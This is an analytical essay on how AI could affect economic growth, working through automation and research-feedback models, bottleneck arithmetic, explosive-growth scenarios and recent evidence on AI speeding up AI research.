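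Researchers' use of AI is changing quickly, so these measurements soon become outdated. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints that disclose substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. Results also vary with the task and the tools. In programming, which is part of much research, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) cites findings ranging from a 55% reduction in time with 2023 tools to a 19% slowdown in a 2025 study.

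Even a reliable estimate from one year wouldn't be enough to determine h. Suppose AI makes researchers 36% more productive and papers are a fair measure of ideas. If the gain stops there and β is 3, output per person ends up about 17% higher, which is a level effect. For θ to keep growing by 2% a year, AI-aided researchers' advantage over unaided ones would have to reach 66% in ten years and 103% in twenty. Measuring h would require repeating the experiment with successive generations of AI, on research tasks whose results matter for productivity.

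## Adding AI that replaces labour in production

AI that helps researchers makes A grow faster, but people still do all the production work that machines can't. The same is true in growth models built around GPTs. In the Helpman–Trajtenberg model, for example, output is q^i × N^ε × X, where X is the number of production workers. A better GPT or a larger set of components makes each worker more productive, but neither increases X.

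Trammell and Korinek explain that labour stays scarce in such an economy because capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not. If output per person grows by 2% a year for a century, each worker ends up with 7.4 times as much capital, but there are no more workers to use it. Extra machines are worth less and less, so lasting growth has to come from making workers more productive. AI could change this by letting machines, which people can build in any number, do work that only people can do now.

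### Zeira's model of automation

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, in the version that Aghion and colleagues present, divides production into tasks. People can do all of them. Once someone has automated a task, a unit of capital can replace a unit of labour in it. Output is

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

where X₁ is the amount of the first task that firms carry out and α₁ is that task's share of total spending. The shares add up to one. If firms use capital and labour efficiently, this reduces to the familiar Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), apart from a constant. But α is now the combined share of all the automated tasks, so automating a task with a 5% share raises α by 0.05.

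Long-run growth of output per person is still g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. Automation raises long-run growth by strengthening the feedback between output and investment. The table sets g at 1.33% and starts with α at one third.

| New value of α | Growth at first | After 30 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (no change) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1/2 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
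| 0.9 | 3.1% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 13.3% |

I calculated the intermediate years assuming that population is constant, capital loses 5% of its value a year and the switch to machines does not itself change output. Growth takes decades to reach its new rate because people first have to build the machines. But the rise is permanent and requires no change in research.

### Why past automation didn't raise growth

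Aghion and colleagues object that if Zeira's model were right, American growth and capital's share of income should have risen for as long as firms have been automating.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) indicates the size of the discrepancy. They had an AI research tool list essential tasks in American business and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given date. On this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If α had risen in step, long-run growth would have gone from 2% to 7% a year. But capital's share rose only from 35% to 42%, and growth didn't increase.

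People may have invented new tasks as fast as they automated old ones, which would keep α constant. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed this explanation in 2016. The answer from Aghion and colleagues depends instead on how easily tasks can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ: the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. (Young's model used the same letter for a different elasticity.)

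Zeira's production function has a σ of exactly 1. If a task becomes half as expensive, firms do twice as much of it, and its share of spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, they do less than twice as much, so the share falls. Activities that improve quickly, such as farming, then shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up a growing share. William Baumol described this in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

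With σ at 0.5 and automation as the only technical progress, the production function of Aghion and colleagues becomes

1/Y = (1 − u)² / K + u² / L

where u is the share of tasks that people still do. However much capital there is, output can't exceed L/u². Halving u raises this limit fourfold, because half as many tasks depend on people and each of them gets twice as many workers.

If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year, u² falls by 2% a year, and output per person grows by 2% a year in the long run. The general formula is

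growth of output per person = x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, capital's share of income settles at 35%. Labour keeps the other 65% although people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Machines eventually do nearly everything, but their output is so cheap that most spending goes to what people do. Automation can't be too fast, though. With these numbers, if x exceeded 7.5%, capital's share would approach 100%.

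Steady automation is therefore compatible with steady growth, which fits the American record better than Zeira's version does. This version also changes the result of the four-step test. If a wave of automation reduces u from 20% to 10% and then stops, output eventually rises nearly fourfold and then stops growing. Zeira's permanent rise in growth becomes a level effect because it depended on σ being exactly 1. Growth now rises permanently only if automation stays faster permanently. For instance, raising x from 1% to 2% raises growth from 2% to 4%.

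This answer also has a weakness, which Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. Growth is steady only if automation is the sole form of technical progress, but tractors and computers keep improving after they have replaced people. In one simulation, A grows by 2% a year, and firms automate just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. GDP growth rises at an increasing rate for 150 years, until the modellers stop the automation.

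### Better machines and wider automation

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, reconcile improving machines with steady growth. The two seem to conflict because GPTs such as engines, electrification and computing took the form of better equipment, but Hirofumi Uzawa proved that steady growth requires technical progress to act as though it multiplied the number of workers, not the number of machines.

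Their model contains two kinds of progress. Machines take over new tasks, and they also get better at the tasks they already do. Capital's share of income is

capital's share = (share of tasks automated) / Z

where Z is an average of how productive machines are at their tasks. If machines do 60% of tasks and Z is 1.8, capital earns a third of income. A 10% rise in Z lowers that share to 30%, because the machines' output becomes cheaper. Automating another 6% of tasks brings it back to a third. Jones and Liu call this a "tug of war". When the two sides balance, growth is steady and the whole of technology looks as if it multiplied workers, even though every invention is a machine.

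Growth on that path follows the same formula as before, x/(1−σ), so it still depends on how quickly people's share of tasks shrinks. If σ is 0.5 and capital earns a third of income, even infinitely productive machines would raise output by only 50% unless they took over new tasks. This may be why computers had a modest effect on growth even though they have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War. Once computers do arithmetic almost for free, making them faster matters only if it lets them do something new.

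Jones and Liu give a reason for the balance between the two sides, which otherwise looks like another knife-edge. In the fuller version of their model, firms choose how much research to devote to each kind of progress, and those choices lead to steady growth. Other models reach a different outcome. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as firms gather data, and they improve as fast at the next task to be automated as at the tasks they already do. Automation eventually spreads to all tasks and outweighs the cost disease, so production comes to depend entirely on capital. A low σ therefore doesn't guarantee that labour keeps a large share of income.

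### How much a bottleneck costs

A bottleneck task is one that stays slow or costly and limits total output because other tasks can't easily replace it. Its effect is easiest to see at a single point in time. Take an economy with σ at 0.5, in which AI takes over tasks that account for 60% of income. Scale everything so that output and the amount of each task start at 1. Then

1/Y = 0.6/X₁ + 0.4/X₂

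where X₁ is the output of the tasks AI has taken over and X₂ is the output of the rest. If X₁ becomes infinite, its term vanishes and Y is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

| Improvement in AI's tasks | Output, other inputs unchanged | AI's tasks as a share of income | Output if freed workers and machines move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Twice as productive | 1.43 | 43% | 1.47 |
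| 10 times | 2.17 | 13% | 2.88 |
| 100 times | 2.46 | 1.5% | 4.73 |
| Infinitely productive | 2.50 | 0% | 6.25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. The last column is higher because firms no longer need people and equipment in the automated tasks and can use them elsewhere. Even then the gain is limited, and improving AI further has no effect. This is a level effect, although a factor of 2.5 or 6.25 would be enormous by historical standards.

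For any share v of income, the general formula, from Jones and Tonetti, is

gain in output = (1 / (1 − v))^(σ / (1 − σ))

with the other inputs unchanged. For the same 60%, output rises 1.5-fold if σ is 0.3, about 16-fold if it is 0.75, and without limit if it is 1. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. They also consider all cognitive work, which they roughly put at a third of GDP. Making that infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 20% with their preferred value of 0.3.

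Their case for a low σ is fairly good for past technologies. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour estimates also include the effect of firms automating when wages are high. Computers fit the pattern, since their share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown immensely.

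None of this evidence shows which tasks will remain bottlenecks. Even if two tasks cannot be substituted for each other, neither is a bottleneck if a machine can do both. According to the abstract of Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth accelerates only after people have automated "the vast majority of the weak links".

### If machines can do everything

When machines can do every task, production no longer needs labour, and output is simply

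Y = A × K

A is now the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines a machine can build per year. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so extra capital doesn't lose its value. The growth rate of output, from Aghion and colleagues, is

growth rate = g + s × A − d

where s is the saving rate, d is the rate at which capital wears out and g is again the growth rate of A.

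| Saving rate | Initial A | Growth of A | Growth at first | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.35 | None | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 1 | None | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 1.33% a year | 3.3% | 10% | 23% |

Full automation is thus not enough for rapid growth. In the earlier example of steady automation, the ratio of output to capital was 0.35. If machines that do everything only match that ratio (A = 0.35) and never improve, growth is still 2%. Better machines or more saving would permanently raise the growth rate, whereas in the usual growth model saving affects only the level of output in the long run.

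If A keeps rising, growth accelerates without limit, which is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, even if people save less as they get richer, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Solow's complaint about assuming constant returns to capital is weaker here. If capital and labour together have constant returns and capital replaces labour entirely, capital alone must have constant returns too, unless something else remains scarce, such as land. With land's share of income constant at 5%, Zeira's formula applies with an α of 0.95. If A grows by 1.33% a year, growth then rises permanently to 27% in the long run instead of continuing to accelerate. On the assumptions of the first table, it would reach 6% after thirty years and 14% after a century. Land or natural resources eventually limit growth if other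 inputs can't easily replace them. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, since resources earn less than 5% of income and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

They also argue that full automation doesn't require a breakthrough that makes machines cheap. Suppose a machine that can do everything a worker does costs $400,000 a year, while the worker earns $50,000. If wages grow by 2% a year, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 104 years, even if it never improves. This requires only that somebody can build such a machine at some price. If people must always do 5% of tasks, wages can rise indefinitely without leading to full automation, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

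### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Economists have tried to estimate how much of the economy AI will affect over the next decade, and by how much. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which small improvements in some tasks raise total productivity by those tasks' share of GDP times their average cost saving. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied to an early version of Acemoglu's estimate by putting different numbers into the same formula.

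| | Acemoglu, 2024 version | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Part of this in which AI will be profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first two rows of Acemoglu's column imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, a figure Cunningham (2025) includes in a comparison of forecasts. The 23% for the profitable share comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI won't get cheaper for a decade. They assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the profitable share to about half. For exposure, they use a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead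 of its tasks. They also include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested such a narrow task.

The objection about prices seems right, and the measured savings come from studies published in 2023, when AI was much weaker than it is now. But the choice between a fifth and three fifths for exposure matters even more, and there is little evidence to guide it. Aghion and Bunel's full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, fairly reflects how uncertain the formula's estimates are.

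Most other estimates fall in between or above. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that Acemoglu's published article puts the gain in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. A group of OECD economists expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to American productivity growth, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025). The Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025) quotes a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points from a related paper by three of them. Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Because Anthropic's and Acemoglu's calculations share the same framework, that post attributes the gap between them to a disagreement about what AI does when people use it.

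All of these figures are for a ten-year surge. Aghion and Bunel describe the gain from automating production as temporary, because it ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. They expect a permanent effect only from AI's contribution to new ideas. Zeira's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on long-run growth if automation itself could raise it permanently. If AI took over all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy, α would rise from 33% to 36%, and long-run growth from 2% to 2.1%. With Aghion and Bunel's 30% of the economy, α would reach 50% and growth 2.7%. Both estimates are generous, since most of the measured savings come from workers who use AI, not from machines that replace them.

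### Projections from past automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth depended on automation. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving as before, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. This supports the view that new technologies kept growth from falling, although they didn't raise it.

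The figure depends heavily on the AI tool's estimate of when firms automated each task. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and most of the result would disappear. The value of σ matters less. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which research is automated as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, output becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

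Some critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and so forecasts growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth.

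Past data can't show whether AI will make growth explode, because that depends on whether the last tasks people do can be automated. In the simulation that follows the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, but their paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

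## Adding AI that replaces researchers

When machines, including AI systems and the computers that run them, replace production workers, output depends more on capital, but people still produce the ideas. If machines also do the research, this creates a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more machines, the machines do more research, and the research raises output again.

Population played a similar role before the Industrial Revolution. Extra output mostly fed extra people, who produced more ideas, which may be why Kremer found faster growth in larger populations. That feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Machine researchers could restore it, since a richer economy can buy more machines.

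### Three outcomes for long-run growth

Let people keep their jobs in production, so that output is still A × K^α × L^(1−α). In the research equation, capital K takes the place of the researchers S:

growth rate of A = θ × K × A^(−β)

Only part of the economy's capital does research, but if that part is a fixed share, θ can absorb it.

Let n be population growth and g the growth of output per person. On a balanced growth path, capital grows as fast as total output, at g + n, while A grows at (1−α) × g. The growth of A is constant only if K grows β times as fast as A, so

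g + n = β × (1−α) × g

g = n / [(1−α) × β − 1]

If the researchers are people whose numbers grow with the population, the same steps give n / [(1−α) × β], without the −1 that comes from the feedback.

With α at one third, β at 3 and n at 1%, growth is 0.5% a year with human researchers and 1.0% with machines. Replacing the researchers therefore doubles the growth rate permanently, without making growth explosive. Growth of 2% a year would need research effort to grow by 4% a year, which people can't sustain forever if the population grows by 1%.

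If A rises by 1%, output and capital eventually rise by 1.5%. The extra machines do 1.5% more research, which raises A by a further 1.5/β percent. When β is 3, each round of this feedback is half the size of the one before, so the total gain is twice the initial one. When β is below 1.5, each round is larger than the last, and Aghion and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite at a finite date. When β is exactly 1.5, the growth rate is constant if the population is constant and rises without limit if the population grows.

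The table shows how long this takes if the population grows by 1% a year, capital loses 5% of its value a year, and machines at first do exactly as much research as people did.

| β | Growth with human researchers | 50 years after machines take over | 100 years after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.75% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% | Rises without limit |
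| 1 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 6.2% | Infinite output after about 175 years |

When β is 3, growth takes about 130 years to rise halfway from 0.5% to 1.0%. Even the explosive case starts slowly. A faster change requires machines to do far more research than people did. If they did eight times as much from the start, output per person would eventually be eight times higher than otherwise when β is 3, compared with 2.8 times without the feedback. This level effect could matter more than the change in the growth rate for a century or longer.

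By the four-step test, machine researchers permit a permanent rise in the growth rate when β is above 1.5. The rise does not depend on a succession of further technologies, and it persists under small changes in β. Increasing β from 3 to 3.1, for example, lowers the long-run rate from 1.0% to 0.94%. The rise does require a growing population, because if n is zero and β is 3, growth declines to zero whether people or machines do the research.

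### Automating production at the same time

The threshold of 1.5 is 1/(1−α), so it rises when machines also take over production tasks. Aghion and colleagues analyse a general version in which capital does a share of the tasks in both activities. If a is the share of research tasks that machines do, and tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1, growth explodes when

a / [(1−α) × β] > 1

This ratio plays the same role as the product of the slopes in the Bresnahan–Trajtenberg model, with quality measured in logarithms. The feedback dies out if the ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The ratio can exceed 1 even if neither production nor research is fully automated. For example, if machines do half of the tasks in each, the ratio exceeds 1 if β is below 1.

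The next table keeps β at 3 and population growth at 1%, and changes capital's share of production.

| Capital's share of production (α) | Growth with human researchers | Growth with half of research tasks automated | Growth with machine researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50% | 0.67% | 1.0% |
| 1/2 | 0.67% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.83% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.1% | 2.5% | Infinite output at a finite date |

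The two kinds of automation reinforce each other. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Do ideas get harder to find for machines too?

All these results depend on β, and the estimates of β come from human research. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why research becomes harder, with different implications for AI.

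One reason research gets harder is the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, each new researcher has to learn more before contributing anything, and can master only a small part of the field. An AI system might absorb much more of what people know, so this difficulty could largely disappear. The other reason is that inventors find the easiest ideas first, which Aghion and colleagues compare to fishing out a pond. AI may speed up the search, but it can't increase the number of easy ideas left.

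Nobody knows how much each reason contributes. If the burden of knowledge accounts for a third of a β of 3 and AI removes it, β falls to 2 and long-run growth rises to 3% instead of 1%. If it accounts for more than half, removing it makes growth explode. The low β for computer chips doesn't show that growth would explode, because the threshold applies to productivity in the whole economy, and better chips raise total output only to the extent that the economy uses them.

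### Machine researchers in the two GPT models

Neither the Helpman–Trajtenberg model nor the Bresnahan–Trajtenberg model contains machine researchers. The following derivations extend the models and are not results from the papers.

In the Helpman–Trajtenberg example, a GPT with a step of 1.5 arrives every thirty years, and a tenth of the workers leave production to develop its components. Suppose a fixed number of machines does this work instead and develops twenty components a year rather than five. The workers stay in production, so output no longer falls by 10%. Producers switch to the new GPT after four years instead of sixteen. If each GPT still ends up with 120 components, output still rises by a factor of 1.5 every thirty years, so long-run growth stays at an average of 1.35% a year.

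Cheaper research might also support more components for each GPT, but this would raise the level of output without raising its long-run growth rate, unless the number of machines grows with output and each GPT has room for more components than the last. In that case, growth doubles to 2.7% a year when ε is 0.5 and accelerates without limit when ε is 1. This requires an endless supply of useful components, which seems unlikely for a single technology.

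Otherwise, machines have to improve the GPTs or make them arrive sooner. If machine research made each GPT multiply A by 2 instead of 1.5, average growth would rise permanently to 2.3%. Now suppose machines search for new GPTs, and production uses capital with α equal to one third. Each GPT again multiplies A by 1.5, so output and the stock of machines eventually grow by a factor of 1.5^1.5, or 1.84. The research needed to find the next GPT grows by a factor of 1.5^β.

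| β | Research needed for the next GPT | Machines available for it | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as much | 1.84 times as many | 18% shorter |
| 1.5 | 1.84 times as much | 1.84 times as many | The same |
| 3 | 3.4 times as much | 1.84 times as many | 84% longer |

These figures assume a constant population and ignore the time people need to build the machines. With β at 1 and a first interval of thirty years, infinitely many GPTs arrive within about 163 years. With β at 3, new GPTs become rarer unless the population grows, even with machines searching for them.

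The Bresnahan–Trajtenberg model has no equation for the economy's income, so it doesn't include output paying for more machines. Raising the slopes of the reaction functions is a rough way to add this. If both slopes are 0.8, with quality in logarithms, a 1% improvement on one side leads to a 0.8% improvement on the other. If the improvement also raises output and pays for machines that let the other side improve by a further 0.1%, the slopes rise to 0.9. The total gain from an initial 1% improvement then rises from 2.78% to 5.26%, which is still a level effect.

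If the extra machines contribute 0.2% instead, the slopes are 1 and improvement never stops. At 0.3%, improvement accelerates. The contribution also has to last. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected innovational complementarity to weaken as a GPT matures, so the machines would also have to offset that decline. If the machines only make research cheaper once, the reaction functions shift without becoming steeper, and the feedback between the technology and its users still dies out.

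### Research tasks that still need people

In the calculations with an elasticity of 1, machines can make up for a shortage of researchers. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 more natural. If the elasticity were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating capital would be enough for explosive growth even without further automation.

With an elasticity below 1, the research tasks that people still do limit the overall pace of research. Suppose AI takes over 95% of research tasks and never learns the rest. As machines become plentiful, the pace comes to depend on the people doing the other 5%. Each of those tasks has far more researchers than before, which produces a large level effect, but growth returns to the rate that human research alone sustains. Aghion and colleagues find that such a one-time increase in automation raises long-run growth only in the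 fully endogenous case, where β is zero.

Suppose instead that automation continues, with AI taking over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, and that the elasticity is 0.5. The effective amount of human research then grows by 2% a year from automation and 1% from population. With β at 1, A grows by 3% a year and output per person by 4.5%, three times the rates without automation. These growth rates are constant, whereas full automation would have led to infinite output.

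With β at 3, the same formula would give growth of 1.5%. However, capital would then grow by 2.5% a year and effective human research by 3%, so machines rather than people would limit research. Growth therefore couldn't stay above the 1.0% that machine researchers can sustain alone. This is why automating tasks faster doesn't always lead to faster growth.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how automating research could weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose machines do the first stage of an innovation and people do the second. As the first stage gets faster, each innovation becomes obsolete sooner, so a firm earns less from paying people to complete it. If innovations followed one another instantly, nobody would pay for the human stage, and growth would taper off. Faster machine research therefore need not mean faster innovation, although public funding or longer-lasting patents might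 prevent this problem.

### Computing power

AI researchers need computers, and so do their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here can be human or artificial, which makes it possible to ask whether progress in AI software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But they can't run twice as many experiments of a given size, so research effort increases by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Progress accelerates if β for AI software is below 0.55. If experiments used no computing power, any β below 1 would be enough.

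The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same initial shares, even unlimited research labour would speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, until computing power increased.

Defenders of rapid growth answer that AI can help with chips too. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the chance that each of three feedbacks could sustain accelerating AI progress alone: about 50% for AI improving its own software, 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI helping to produce more chips. The high figure for production makes sense because building more factories doesn't require new ideas. These estimates are subjective and concern only AI progress. Faster economic growth would also require AI to be useful outside its own industry.

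### Slow experiments and physical limits

Many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug requires one year of analysis and four years of trials. AI that did the analysis instantly would shorten the project from five years to four. Running more trials at once would let researchers test more drugs, but each drug would still take four years.

A minimum testing time can also prevent an explosion. If each generation of a product is 20% better than the last and needs a year of testing, the product can't improve by more than 20% a year, however many machines work on it. Growth could be very fast by historical standards, but it would not accelerate forever. The assumption is weaker where simulations can replace experiments, and where researchers don't have to finish testing one generation before they design the next.

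Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that could improve its own intelligence without limit. Production also requires physical tasks, so the effect on output depends on how far intelligence can raise productivity in those tasks. If it can do so without limit, output explodes soon after intelligence does, but if productivity in even one essential task has a natural maximum, output stays finite.

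Power stations are one of their examples. Carnot's theorem sets a maximum for the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. With steam at 600°C and cooling at 30°C, the maximum is 65%, so a station that already reaches 45% can produce at most 1.45 times as much electricity from the same fuel, however intelligent its designers are. But people can build more stations or use other sources of energy, so a limit on one machine doesn't necessarily limit the economy.

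Energy sets a more general limit. People use energy equal to less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If energy use grew in line with output, growth of 2% a year could continue for more than 400 years before energy use matched that sunlight, and growth of 30% a year could continue for a little over 30 years. Physical limits therefore rule out endless explosive growth but allow several decades of it.

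### Models of explosive growth and their critics

Recent models combine these feedbacks and limits. *GATE* (2025), built by the research organisation Epoch AI, links automation and a semi-endogenous growth model to the computing power used to develop AI. Investment responds to the returns that AI offers, but adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. Users can choose their own assumptions, so the model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for producing a single forecast.

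In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive. Besides this technological feedback, there is an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

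Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software, and that the same is true of chips. Each feedback would die out by itself. But if a 1% improvement in either also improves the other by 0.4%, each round of improvements is 1.1 times as large as the last, and progress accelerates. An estimate of β for one sector alone leaves out these links between sectors, so it could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

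In the simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, which is the condition at the centre of the dispute.

Charles Jones doubts that AI will meet that condition soon. He observes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his model with Tonetti, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, much as in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, but even in their fastest simulation, the explosion takes decades. According to Conversable Economist's (2026) summary of the published version of Jones's argument, AI's capabilities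 may keep growing very rapidly while its effect on total growth stays modest for a decade or two.

Jones argues from the long record of computers becoming immensely faster without a lasting acceleration in growth, which his low elasticity explains. The case for an explosion is that AI, unlike computers, might be able to do every research task, including choosing the hypothesis, which would leave no human bottleneck. The historical record can't refute this, since no past technology came close to doing every research task. But the record does make it hard to accept an explosion within six years when only 5% of research outside software is automated, because testing a new drug or building a chip factory currently takes years.

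Acceleration in AI software could also be temporary. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a semi-endogenous model to study AI that fully automates AI research. They estimate a 60% chance that the resulting surge fits more than three years of progress at the current pace into one year. The outcome depends on the initial speed-up, how quickly returns to software research diminish and how close software already is to its maximum efficiency. If there is such a maximum, software progress alone gives a level effect, although that effect might be large enough to set off the other feedbacks.

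### How much AI research AI can do

Evidence on machine researchers comes mostly from AI companies, because they use AI most heavily in their own research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that trend continued, in less than two years models could do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours of work.

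The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One plausible kind of error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would shift the date for year-long tasks by about four months.

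A longer time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every kind of research task. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI more easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, than on choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Jones has this kind of bottleneck in mind. But models are improving at such tasks too, so the bottleneck may not last.

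### Has AI sped up its own development?

METR also studied whether AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. They tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

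The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when other companies' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors) points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful here, since growth models disagree mainly about bottlenecks.

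If the doubling is real, AI must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that software research would have to advance about two to three times as fast as before, because better software is only one source of AI progress. Labour is also only one input to software research. If it matters as much as computing power, it has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

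Her calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's shares, doubling the pace of software research through labour alone would take eleven times as much labour, and tripling it would be impossible. Either the bottleneck is weaker than that, or part of the speed-up came from extra computing power.

Tadepalli argues for the second explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computers for them, and he calculates that this reduces AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. In a growth model, these purchases are part of the feedback if AI's output pays for them. If they depend on investors' optimism, they can stop before the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

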